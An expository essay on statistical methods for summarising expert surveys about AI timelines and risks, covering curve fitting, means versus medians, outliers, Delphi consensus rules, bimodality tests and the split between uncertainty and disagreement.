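To get the headline dates in its surveys, AI Impacts first fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability. A gamma curve rises smoothly, and two numbers determine its shape. AI Impacts then averages the curves' heights in each year, and the headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

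A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The averaged curve barely changed when he used curves that passed through every point, so the choice of fit hardly affects the headline figure, though it matters for studying individual respondents.

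Averaging also hides how respondents were divided. For full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. The averaged curve passes between these clusters and looks as smooth as it would if every respondent were unsure. Answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were also widely spread, but he did not see two strongly separated clusters.

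A reader may also misunderstand the narrow band around the averaged curve on AI Impacts' graph. The band is a 95% confidence interval, so it shows how precisely a sample of this size estimates the average. Grace and colleagues point out that it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had replied, not because the forecasts had converged. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

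Adamczewski prefers a median curve, which follows the middle respondent's probability in each year, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it partly because the median of the probabilities and the median of the years produce the same curve. The mean and median can differ widely for early dates. Respondents who estimated the chance of HLMI within ten years gave a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, while for 40 years the figures were 54.6% and 50%. A median curve also rises more steeply because it ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, and this makes the experts look more certain as a group.

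Adamczewski also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, with an even chance in 2073, because six of the seven articles he found that cited either date cited only the one for HLMI, which is much earlier. But 2073 has the same fault as 2043.5 on the invented panel, since it falls between two contradictory answers, and the contradiction is one of the survey's most important results. His other proposal, to publish the range of the middle half of respondents, is more useful. For automation by 2048, that range ran from a 1% to a 60% chance.

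The rules don't always give such different results. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an earlier expert survey that also used gamma curves, gives medians, means and aggregate forecasts side by side for five scenarios. The 50% dates were 10, 25, 32.5, 50 and 50 years away by the median, and about 12, 25, 33, 50 and 56 years away by the aggregate forecast. Readers can see from the table that the choice made little difference.

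### The extinction answers

The choice greatly affects AI Impacts' figures on extinction. In 2023, Grace and colleagues put three versions of the question to separate groups. Each version asked about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
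| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents answered 5% or less. In the first row, that half contributes at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%, so the other half contributes at least 13.7. The mean therefore depends mostly on the more worried respondents, while doubling their answers would not change the median.

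The median and the mean are both legitimate, but they serve different purposes. A journalist who wants to describe a typical researcher should use the median. A ministry that doesn't know which researcher to believe has a reason to use the mean, which is the probability it would get by giving each researcher an equal chance of being right. Writers can mislead readers by quoting one figure without saying which it is, or by treating one as a correction of the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives only the mean of 14.4%, labelled as such, beside a list of named people whose estimates range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. A reader could easily conclude that a typical researcher puts the risk at about one in seven. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives both the median (5%) and the mean (16.2%) for the broader version, which takes only a few more words.

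In the survey from December 2024, the median for the broader version was 10%, up from 5% the year before. According to Portfolio, the mean rose only about two points, to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or more. Across the three versions together, 51% did. A headline saying that researchers' estimate of extinction risk had doubled would be correct about the median but would exaggerate how far opinion moved.

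In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles for the same survey as 1% and 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. A reader replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. If so, a ministry could act without choosing an average, although it would still have to deal with the quarter of respondents who say 1% or less.

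### "Never" and dates with a condition

The analyst also has to decide how to treat people who answered "never". Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages and reported their number separately. Seven people said "never" for the 50% date, and 28 of the 170 did for the 90% date. The published median of 2075 for the 90% date therefore describes only the people who named a year. If the 28 were counted as later than any year, the median would be the year by which about 60% of the named dates fall, which is probably later than 2075. On the invented panel, if the expert who said 2100 had said "never", the median would be 2043.5 with that answer counted as the latest and 2032 with it left out.

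In 2023, AI Impacts replaced "never" answers with 100 million years, which makes a plain mean of the dates useless. In Adamczewski's table of raw answers, the mean number of years until FAOL has a 50% chance is 784,000, while the median is 70. Eight "never" answers in a thousand would be enough to produce a mean that high. Averaging the probabilities for each year still gives a usable result, because a respondent who answered "never" contributes almost 0% in any year of interest. But if a tenth of respondents said "never", the averaged curve could not rise above 90% in any period that matters. People who give low probabilities even for distant years also lower the curve. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the averaged FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

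Another approach is to ask first whether the event will happen by some distant year, and then when it will happen if it does. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

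"Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition. Someone who accepted both of the experts' figures, an 80% chance that the condition holds and a 50% chance of agreement by 2050 if it does, would give only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 that AGI exists (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The same person would give a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. They would therefore reach a 50% chance, without the condition, between 2050 and 2065, or at about 2057 if the probability rises steadily between those years.

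However, there may be no expert who gave both median answers. The institute took each median separately, so the expert in the middle on the first question need not be in the middle on the second. An invented example with three experts shows how much this can matter.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
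| A | 100% | 2040 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 2070 | 20% | 16% |
| C | 50% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |

The panel medians are 80% and 2050, as in the real survey. But the 80% comes from expert B and the 2050 from expert C, and nobody holds both views. The median overall chance by 2050 is 25%, though it could be above 40% for a different panel with the same medians. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two figures first and taking the median of the products. For a reader who has only the published medians, 40% is an illustration and not the panel's forecast.

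### What to do with an outlier

To decide which answers are far enough from the rest to examine, analysts commonly flag any that are more than one and a half interquartile ranges beyond the nearer quartile. On the invented panel, the late limit is about 2111, so 2100 is not flagged, although it is 25 years later than the next answer. On the comparison panel, the limit is about 2057, so 2100 would be flagged. The rule is more lenient on the invented panel because the split in its answers widens the interquartile range. That panel's early limit is 1981, so no forecast could be flagged as too early, and automatically deleting flagged answers could only move the result towards earlier dates.

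The next step is to check for errors. AI Impacts asked for a number of years, but some respondents typed a calendar year, such as 2033 instead of 10. Read as a number of years, 2033 would be a forecast for the year 4056. Grace and colleagues corrected these answers by subtracting 2023 from values between 2000 and 3000, and reported this in the paper. The correction is sensible, though it would also turn a genuine answer of 2,500 years into 477. In a Delphi study, the organisers can contact the panel again and ask what they meant.

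If an expert meant to give an extreme answer, the analyst should read the rationale. Suppose an expert answered 2100 and wrote that robots will be too expensive for most trades. This expert was counting physical work, and others on the panel may not have been, so the analyst should check the question's wording. If the expert instead wrote that shortages of chips and electricity will slow progress for decades, the answer reflects a real disagreement and belongs in the result. A missing rationale is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

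The analyst should then calculate the result with and without the extreme answer and print both. For the invented panel, the report could say that the median is 2043.5, or 2032 without the latest date. A gap that large suggests that the panel may be split, which readers couldn't tell from either number alone. When the outliers make little difference, as in the football study by Beiderbeck and colleagues, one sentence saying so is enough. An analyst should never delete an answer without reporting it, because readers would not know that anybody held that view.

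There is a good case for trimming as a general rule. The analyst can choose the amount before seeing any answers and apply it equally to both ends, which makes it hard to deliberately remove experts whose answers are inconvenient. Typing errors and protest answers often end up among the extremes. Experts also often misjudge how much they know. In the studies that Cooke and colleagues collected, about three-quarters of the 530 experts gave ranges that failed a standard statistical test of accuracy.

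But trimming extreme answers can also remove the argument behind them. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish press report, describes a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at one university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low, and some said too little is known to give an estimate. If all 50 had given a number, three answers of about 70% would have added about four percentage points to the mean. The three professors may have influenced one another, so their estimates may not be independent evidence. A report should print their estimates and mention that they work at the same university. It should also mention the people who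 declined to give a number, since no average can include them.

Extreme answers are sometimes better informed than the median. On the Forecasting Research Institute's programming question, the median expert forecast a best score of 33% in 2030, and a model reached that soon after the survey closed. The top quarter of superforecasters had forecast at least 60%, so the forecasts that a trimming rule would have discounted then looked better than the median. This is only one case, and a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the model's score came from solving five of 15 problems. It is also too early to know whether the best score in 2030 will be close to 60%.

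An expert's distance from the rest of the panel is a poor guide to whether that expert is right, and past accuracy is probably a better one. Cooke and colleagues give more weight to experts whose ranges were accurate and narrow on test questions from their own field. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted combination scored better than the equally weighted one in 42 of 49 studies. They also shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. In most studies, the real experts differed from one another more than the shuffled ones did, so the differences in skill were unlikely to be luck. Under this method, an expert with an unusual view can gain influence, which is impossible with trimming.

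Nobody can score a forecast for 2060 yet, but checkable questions like LEAP's can test forecasters' skill. The Forecasting Research Institute intends to find out who was most accurate on questions like the programming one and what those people believe about other topics. Their long-run views will be worth reading, although someone who predicts next year's test scores well may have no special skill at predicting events decades away.

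## Measuring spread and testing for two camps

An analyst should plot every answer before calculating any measure of spread. Each dot in the chart below is one expert on the invented panel or the comparison panel.

| Years | Invented panel | Comparison panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2034 | ●●●●●● | |
| 2035–2044 | | ●●●●●●● |
| 2045–2054 | | ●●●● |
| 2055–2064 | ●●● | ● |
| 2065–2074 | ● | |
| 2075–2084 | ● | |
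| 2085–2094 | | |
| 2095–2104 | ● | |

A reader can see at once that the invented panel has a tight early group, twenty empty years and a late group that trails off towards 2100. But the apparent grouping depends on the width of the periods. With 25-year periods from 2025, the counts are 6, 4, 1 and 1, which looks like a single group with a long tail. An analyst should try several widths, or plot the exact dates if there are few enough.

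### Measures of spread and their blind spots

A plot for every question takes up too much space when a survey has thirty questions, so the table gives three common measures of spread for dates. Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles, xᵢ is one expert's date, m is the mean and n is the number of experts.

| Measure | Formula | Invented panel | Comparison panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range | Q₃ − Q₁ | 32.5 years | 6.5 years |
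| Standard deviation (s) | √(Σ(xᵢ − m)² / (n − 1)) | 23.3 years | 5.4 years |
| Coefficient of variation | s / m, counting years from 2026 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

All three correctly show that the invented panel is more spread out, but none shows that it has two groups. Twelve dates spaced about five and a half years apart would have the same interquartile range as the invented panel and no large gap. The interquartile range also ignores the outer quarters of the answers. If ten of twelve experts named dates in the early 2040s and the other two said 2100, the interquartile range would be a few years at most, and the report would omit the minority's view.

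The standard deviation depends on every answer, so one distant answer can change it a lot. Without the expert who said 2100, the invented panel's standard deviation falls from 23.3 to 17.9 years.

The coefficient of variation is a poor measure for dates because it depends on the year the analyst counts from. For the invented panel, using calendar years gives a coefficient of 0.011, which looks like near-unanimity. Counting from 2026 gives 0.99 and counting from 2027 gives 1.03, although the forecasts are the same.

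Many surveys ask for ratings, for example from 1 ("not at all vulnerable") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable"). A popular measure of how spread out the ratings are is the share within one point of the median. The table compares two invented sets of 20 ratings.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s | 0, 1, 5, 11, 3 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 |
| Median | 4 | 3 |
| Share within one point of the median | 95% | 100% |
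| Share exactly on the median | 55% | 0% |
| Interquartile range | 1 | 2 |
| Van der Eijk's agreement index | 0.65 | 0.17 |

In set B, half the experts answered 2 and half answered 4. The median is 3, which nobody chose. Every rating is within one point of the median, so the share within one point is 100% even though the panel is split.

The agreement index in the last row, which the political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed in 2001, does take account of gaps. It equals 1 if everyone gives the same rating, 0 if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale, and −1 if half the panel is at each end. The analyst calculates it in three steps:

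1. Divide the ratings into layers. The first layer takes an equal number of ratings from every scale point that has any, as many as the least-used of these points can supply. The next layer does the same with what is left, until no ratings remain.
2. Give each layer a score of U × (1 − (S − 1) / (K − 1)), where K is the number of points on the scale and S is the number of points the layer uses. U is 1 if those points are next to one another.
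3. Average the scores, weighting each layer by its share of the ratings.

If a layer has a gap, U depends on the sets of three scale points in which the layer uses exactly two. T₁ is the number of these sets in which the used points are the first two or the last two, and T₂ is the number in which the unused point lies between them. Then U = ((K − 2)T₁ − (K − 1)T₂) / ((K − 2)(T₁ + T₂)). Set B is a single layer with T₁ = 2 and T₂ = 1, so U is 2/9 and the index is 2/9 × 3/4, or 0.17.

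A low index score, near zero, could mean either a moderate split or a nearly even spread. To use the index for dates, the analyst would also have to sort them into periods, and the choice of periods would affect the result.

### How a threshold changes the verdict

A Delphi study usually decides whether its experts agree by setting a consensus threshold on one of these measures, but there is no standard threshold. *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* (von der Gracht, 2012) reviews the method's history since the 1960s and identifies 15 types of measure for consensus or for stability (answers no longer changing between rounds). It also reports that some researchers made mistakes in their statistical tests.

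Beiderbeck and colleagues accept consensus if the interquartile range is at most a quarter of the scale, which they take to be 1.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That rule is hard to apply to dates, which have no natural scale. Müller and Bostrom let respondents name any year up to 5000, and a quarter of that range is more than 700 years. By that standard, the invented panel would count as having reached consensus. For their own open-ended date questions, Beiderbeck and colleagues looked at histograms and at how many experts chose the most common answer.

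*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 experts, has a stricter rule for ratings. According to its methods section, at least 90% of ratings must be within one point of the median and more than 60% must be exactly on it. A supplementary file gives the second threshold as 50%, and the notes to the figures mention only the 90% condition. All these rules can be applied to set A.

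| Rule | Result for set A | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of at most 1.25 | 1 | Yes |
| At least 90% within one point of the median | 95% | Yes |
| The same, and more than 50% on the median | 95% and 55% | Yes |
| The same, and more than 60% on the median | 95% and 55% | No |

The same twenty ratings therefore count as agreement on one page of the study and as disagreement on another. The second condition is useful because without it set B would pass too, but readers need to know which version the researchers used.

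A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing set A can choose one that gives the result they want. Under *CREDES Criteria*, a reporting checklist for Delphi studies, researchers should therefore fix the criterion beforehand unless the study is exploratory. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of 287 studies, 36% had set their definition of consensus in advance and 3% had set it afterwards. For the other 61%, the timing was unclear or unreported. Yet Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, found that about 98 of 100 randomly sampled Delphi studies claimed to assess consensus.

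Panel size also affects the interquartile range. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) simulated three-round Delphi studies in which experts began with random ratings from 1 to 10 and then moved towards the nearest cluster of opinion. When the number of experts varied between 6 and 50, the typical interquartile range varied by up to 40% of its maximum, or about 3.6 points. None of the other eight measures depended as much on panel size.

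The interquartile range, however, barely changed with the experts' willingness to move. Between total stubbornness and total conformity, it changed by about 8% of its maximum, while Fleiss' kappa, a measure of exact agreement beyond what chance would produce, changed by 0.50 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. This is probably because experts who move towards the nearest cluster can form tight camps without bringing the camps closer together. Real experts don't begin with random opinions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. Still, it would be unwise to judge a panel of ten and a panel of fifty by the same interquartile range.

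### Four steps in a bipolarity analysis

A bipolarity analysis tests for opposed groups whose members agree among themselves. It begins with the histogram, and three statistical methods can then check any pattern visible there. These methods give conflicting results on the invented panel.

The dip test, which J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, compares the answers with the closest pattern that has a single peak. The analyst draws a staircase that rises by 1/n at each of the n experts' dates, so its height in any year is the share of experts who named that year or an earlier one. A population with one peak would produce a curve that steepens up to the peak and flattens after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the staircase and the best-fitting curve of this kind. To judge whether the dip is large, the analyst simulates thousands of panels of the same size from an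 evenly spread population and counts how many have a dip at least as big.

With twelve answers, the dip can range from 0.04 to 0.25. The comparison panel has the lowest possible value. The invented panel has a dip of about 0.12, because its staircase stays flat from 2032 to 2055 and then climbs again. Panels this small often have fairly large dips by chance, so this result is only weak evidence of two camps.

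The bimodality coefficient relies on two features of a distribution. Skewness (g) measures how lopsided it is, and excess kurtosis (k) measures how much it owes to extreme values compared with a bell curve. Two well-separated groups of similar size leave few answers near the mean and few far beyond the groups, which makes the kurtosis low. With the usual correction for small samples, the formulas are:

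- g = n / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) × Σ((xᵢ − m) / s)³
- c = 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3))
- k = n(n + 1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)) × Σ((xᵢ − m) / s)⁴ − c
- coefficient = (g² + 1) / (k + c)

Analysts usually take a bimodality coefficient above 0.555 as a sign of two groups. That cutoff is 5/9, the coefficient of a perfectly even spread in a very large sample. For the invented panel, the skewness g is 0.90, the excess kurtosis k is 0.16 and the sample-size term c is 4.03. The coefficient, (g² + 1) / (k + c), is therefore (0.82 + 1) / (0.16 + 4.03), or 0.43. This is well below the cutoff, even though the chart shows a clear gap between 2032 and 2055.

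The next table shows why. The uncorrected version treats the twelve answers as a complete population.

| Twelve answers | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison panel | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Evenly spaced dates | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Invented panel | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Six experts on one date and six on another | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Comparison panel with 2055 mistyped as 3000 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

With the correction, even a perfect split of twelve experts scores 0.63, so almost any variation within the camps lowers the score below 0.555, a cutoff designed for large samples. The score for evenly spaced dates is a fairer standard for a panel of twelve, and the invented panel exceeds it. Late answers also lower the panel's score. Without the expert who said 2100, the corrected coefficient rises to 0.49.

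The last row shows a worse fault, which is that the coefficient also rises when a distribution is lopsided. A single typing error there gives a panel that agrees a higher score than one that is perfectly split. AI forecasts often have a long tail of late dates, so a high coefficient in a large survey may reflect only that tail. Analysts should therefore always report the histogram with the coefficient.

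The last method compares two models of the answers, one with a single bell curve and one with two. Two curves always fit at least as well because they have five adjustable numbers instead of two. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for each adjustable number, and a lower BIC is better. For the invented panel, the BIC is about 114 with one curve and about 99 with two, which is strong support for two groups.

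Part of that lead, though, arises because the single curve is symmetrical and fits the data badly. A single curve with a long late tail (a lognormal curve, counting years from 2026) scores about 105, which cuts the lead from 15 points to 6. The software also has to rule out curves that narrow to a single year, because two experts on the invented panel said 2030 and a curve that narrows to that year fits their answers infinitely well.

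For the same twelve answers, the corrected coefficient indicates no camps, the uncorrected coefficient and the model comparison indicate two, and the dip test is inconclusive. A researcher who wanted a particular result could easily choose the method that gives it.

Such a gap could also arise by chance. If ten experts chose dates at random between fixed ends at 2028 and 2100, the chance that the sixth and seventh answers would be at least 23 years apart is about 2%, but the chance that some neighbouring pair would be that far apart is about 23%. The 2% applies only if the analyst had decided to look at the middle before seeing the data. The widest gap on the invented panel is the 25 years between 2075 and 2100, which would not suggest two camps because only one expert is on the far side.

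With a small panel, a test that finds no camps is very weak evidence that there are none. The report should print every answer and state that six experts named dates up to 2032, six named dates from 2055 on, and nobody named one in between. Those counts hold regardless of the test results, but twelve people are too few to show whether the wider field is divided in the same way. A survey with hundreds of respondents has the opposite problem, because its tests can detect patterns that have nothing to do with camps.

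### Camps that the questionnaire creates

People who are asked for a year tend to give a round one. If everyone on the comparison panel rounded to the nearest decade, with years ending in 5 rounded up, seven would say 2040, four would say 2050 and one would say 2060. A histogram of single years would then show two tall columns with nothing between them, and in a large survey the dip test would probably report more than one peak. A report can guard against this by checking whether respondents skipped any round years. The gap in the invented panel contains 2040 and 2050, which are two of the most tempting round answers, so rounding can't explain it.

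The ends of a scale can also produce false camps. Suppose experts' dates are spread evenly from 2040 to 2120 and each expert is sure to within five years. If a survey asks them for the probability of arrival by 2080, nearly half will answer close to 0% and nearly half close to 100%, so the probabilities form two camps although the dates have no gap. Some of the clustering that Adamczewski found in forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100 could have arisen this way. An analyst who finds two groups of probabilities should also look at the dates, if the survey collected them.

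Ambiguous questions are harder to detect, because they can't be identified from the numbers alone. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged how severe the harm from each risk would be, and financial losses above $100 billion counted as catastrophic. One expert on false information wrote that global losses from scams were already far above "the catastrophic $20B level", which was not the questionnaire's threshold. Another, writing about AI that performs worse for some groups of people, asked whether to count all the resulting harm or only the harm that would not have happened without AI. Experts who interpreted the questions differently could give very different probabilities of catastrophe even if they agreed about what would happen.

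One risk that Saeri and colleagues asked about was the welfare of AI systems, but their scale of harms covered only people and institutions. Written comments showed that experts had interpreted the question inconsistently, so the researchers left this risk out of their main figures and published the ratings in a supplement. They warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. Without the comments, they might have mistaken different readings of the question for a disagreement about AI.

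### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran one of the largest Delphi studies on AI, with three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The study shows both how to measure agreement carefully and how a headline can leave out disagreement.

They recruited participants in four ways: emailing a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals; asking participants to nominate colleagues; letting people volunteer through a public form; and contacting people through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were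 in North America or Europe. Nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Apart from a question about their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This restriction keeps out uninformed guesses, but it means a different group judged each risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that people may be especially worried about their own field, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

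For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy or privacy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors are to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor is for dealing with it.

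#### Agreement at the ends of the scale

The consensus rule covered the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating of an actor's vulnerability was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but in only 14% where it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree about who is highly vulnerable but disagree about the middle of the scale.

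How much this contrast means depends on which version of the rule produced the percentages. If the rule was only the 90% condition, the contrast is impressive, because the panel would have met the stricter standard more often. With a median of 5, at least 90% of the ratings must be 4 or 5, whereas with a median of 3 they may be 2, 3 or 4.

The second condition works in the opposite direction. The requirement that more than 50% of ratings fall on the median is automatically met when the median is 5 on a five-point scale, because more than half the ratings must then be 5. But a panel can have a median of 3 even if nobody chose 3, as set B shows. Including the second condition would therefore mean that some of the contrast came from the scale itself. Experts who think users are very vulnerable and experts who think they are overwhelmingly vulnerable also have to give the same rating, because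 the scale stops at 5.

A histogram is most needed when the median is moderate, because the panel may consider an actor moderately vulnerable or may be divided over whether the actor is vulnerable at all.

#### What the figure of 18 risks hides

MIT's public website for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the best-known result first: 18 of the 24 risks carry at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years if present practices continue. With pragmatic measures, five risks remain above 10%. Each probability is the mean of the experts' answers, but this appears only in the site's chart captions.

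Catastrophe was also the outcome the experts disagreed about most. Saeri and colleagues write that the median scores for expected harm were close to the "substantial" level, while experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities, misaligned AI and the centralization of power. Saeri and colleagues reasonably did not apply a consensus threshold to these answers, since a rule for single ratings doesn't suit a probability distribution. But they could have printed the quartiles of the experts' probabilities.

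For the five most severe risks, they do print a 95% confidence interval around the mean. Like the band on AI Impacts' graph, this interval doesn't directly show how much the experts disagreed. But its width depends on the number of raters (n) and the spread of their answers, so a reader can estimate the standard deviation by multiplying the width by √n and dividing by 3.92.

| Risk | Raters | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval for the mean | Implied standard deviation |
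|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

(The last column is an estimate. If only two-thirds of the listed raters answered the question, the standard deviations would be about a fifth smaller.)

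In every row, the implied standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since probabilities cannot be below zero, this normally means that a minority gave much higher answers than the rest. For dangerous capabilities, the mean and standard deviation would be almost the same if three-quarters of the experts had said 6% and a quarter had said 67%. Most experts would then put the risk below 10%, but it would still be among the 18 in the headline. The real answers were probably less neatly divided, but the published means do not rule out such a split.

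The count of 18 is also less certain than it looks. False information is one of the five most severe risks, yet its interval extends below 10%, and others in the 18 may well be closer to 10%. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stay above 10% with pragmatic measures, but its mean is 12% and only 34 people rated it. If their answers were as spread out as those on false information, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that they use 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and that small changes to the definitions of harm could move some risks across it. The website, by contrast, says that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be considered "intolerable" under most risk-governance frameworks. A mean above 10% may be a fair reason for action, but it doesn't show that most of the experts put the risk that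 high.

The question about top concerns better shows how divided the panel was. Each of the 272 experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. No other risk reached 23%. Nearly three-quarters of the experts left out the most common choice. Saeri and colleagues describe this as dispersion rather than consensus.

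The supplementary files plot the confidence intervals for all the risks, but they have no table showing how widely the experts' answers varied on each risk and no comparison between rounds. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts already agreed in September or moved together after seeing one another's ratings and comments. The later questionnaires also came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, so experts could keep those answers without any effort. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate both the spread and the changes between rounds.

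Comparing the median and spread across rounds takes little space. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* does this for one item in a three-round study. The item's median importance rating fell from 3 to 2 and then stayed at 2, while the standard deviation fell from 1.78 to 1.03 and then to 0.60. Between the second and third rounds, the experts' ratings moved closer together even though the median did not change.

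## Separating each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts

Suppose a ministry asks two experts what share of office work AI will do in ten years, and pools their probability distributions with equal weight. The pooled distribution has a mean of 20% and lies mostly between 0% and 40%. Both experts may think 20% is the best guess but be very unsure, or one may be confident that the share will be about 10% and the other that it will be about 30%.

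If two experts are both unsure, it makes little difference which one a ministry listens to. The ministry needs to either plan for the whole range of outcomes or wait for more evidence. If the experts are confident and contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. The ministry then has good reason to ask what they believe differently, compare their records on similar questions, and look for an early development that they predict differently.

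Researchers who have only single-number forecasts often use the spread among them as a proxy for uncertainty. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, tested this on a European Central Bank survey in which about 50 forecasters each quarter give both a single figure and a distribution for inflation, growth and unemployment a year ahead. Uncertainty and disagreement were barely correlated. Some forecasters were consistently less certain than others, while how much forecasters disagreed depended mostly on the period. Those who disagreed more with the rest also tended to be less accurate, though that may not hold for AI forecasts made decades ahead.

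### The law of total variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The law of total variance splits the variance of a pooled distribution into two parts that add up exactly:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

In symbols, Y is the outcome, I is an expert picked at random, E is an average, V is a variance, and the upright bar means "given":

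V[Y] = E[V(Y | I)] + V(E[Y | I])

When experts' forecasts are pooled with equal weight, the total variance is the average of the experts' own variances (within-expert uncertainty) plus the variance of their means (between-expert disagreement). If two experts have means of 10 and 30 and standard deviations of 5, the within-expert part is 5², or 25. Each mean is 10 away from the pooled mean of 20, so the between-expert part is 10², or 100. Disagreement therefore makes up 100/125, or 80%, of the total variance.

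| Two experts | Within | Between | Total | Disagreement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 10 and 30, standard deviations 5 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 80% |
| Means 10 and 30, standard deviations 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Means 20 and 20, standard deviations 11.2 | 125 | 0 | 125 | 0% |

The pooled distributions in the first and last rows have the same mean and standard deviation. The shares also exaggerate the contrast between disagreement and uncertainty because they are based on variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. In the first row, disagreement has four times the variance of uncertainty but only twice the standard deviation (10 versus 5).

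The invented panel's dates alone aren't enough to calculate disagreement's share of the total variance, which also depends on how uncertain each expert is. If we treat each date as the mean of that expert's distribution, the variance between experts is 499. Disagreement would then make up 95% of the total variance if each of the twelve experts had a standard deviation of 5 years, but only 36% if each had a standard deviation of 30 years.

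### LEAP's 49% and 51%

In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that within-expert uncertainty explained 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts and disagreement explained 51%. These figures cover all the questions on which experts could express their uncertainty. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each expert gives three percentiles for a quantity. An expert might say that there is a 25% chance that generative AI will assist with less than 9% of US work hours in 2030, a 50% chance of less than 18% and a 75% chance of less than 28%.
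2. The researchers fit a curve to the three numbers, choosing the one whose own percentiles come closest to them. They use a beta curve if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma curve if it has only one limit.
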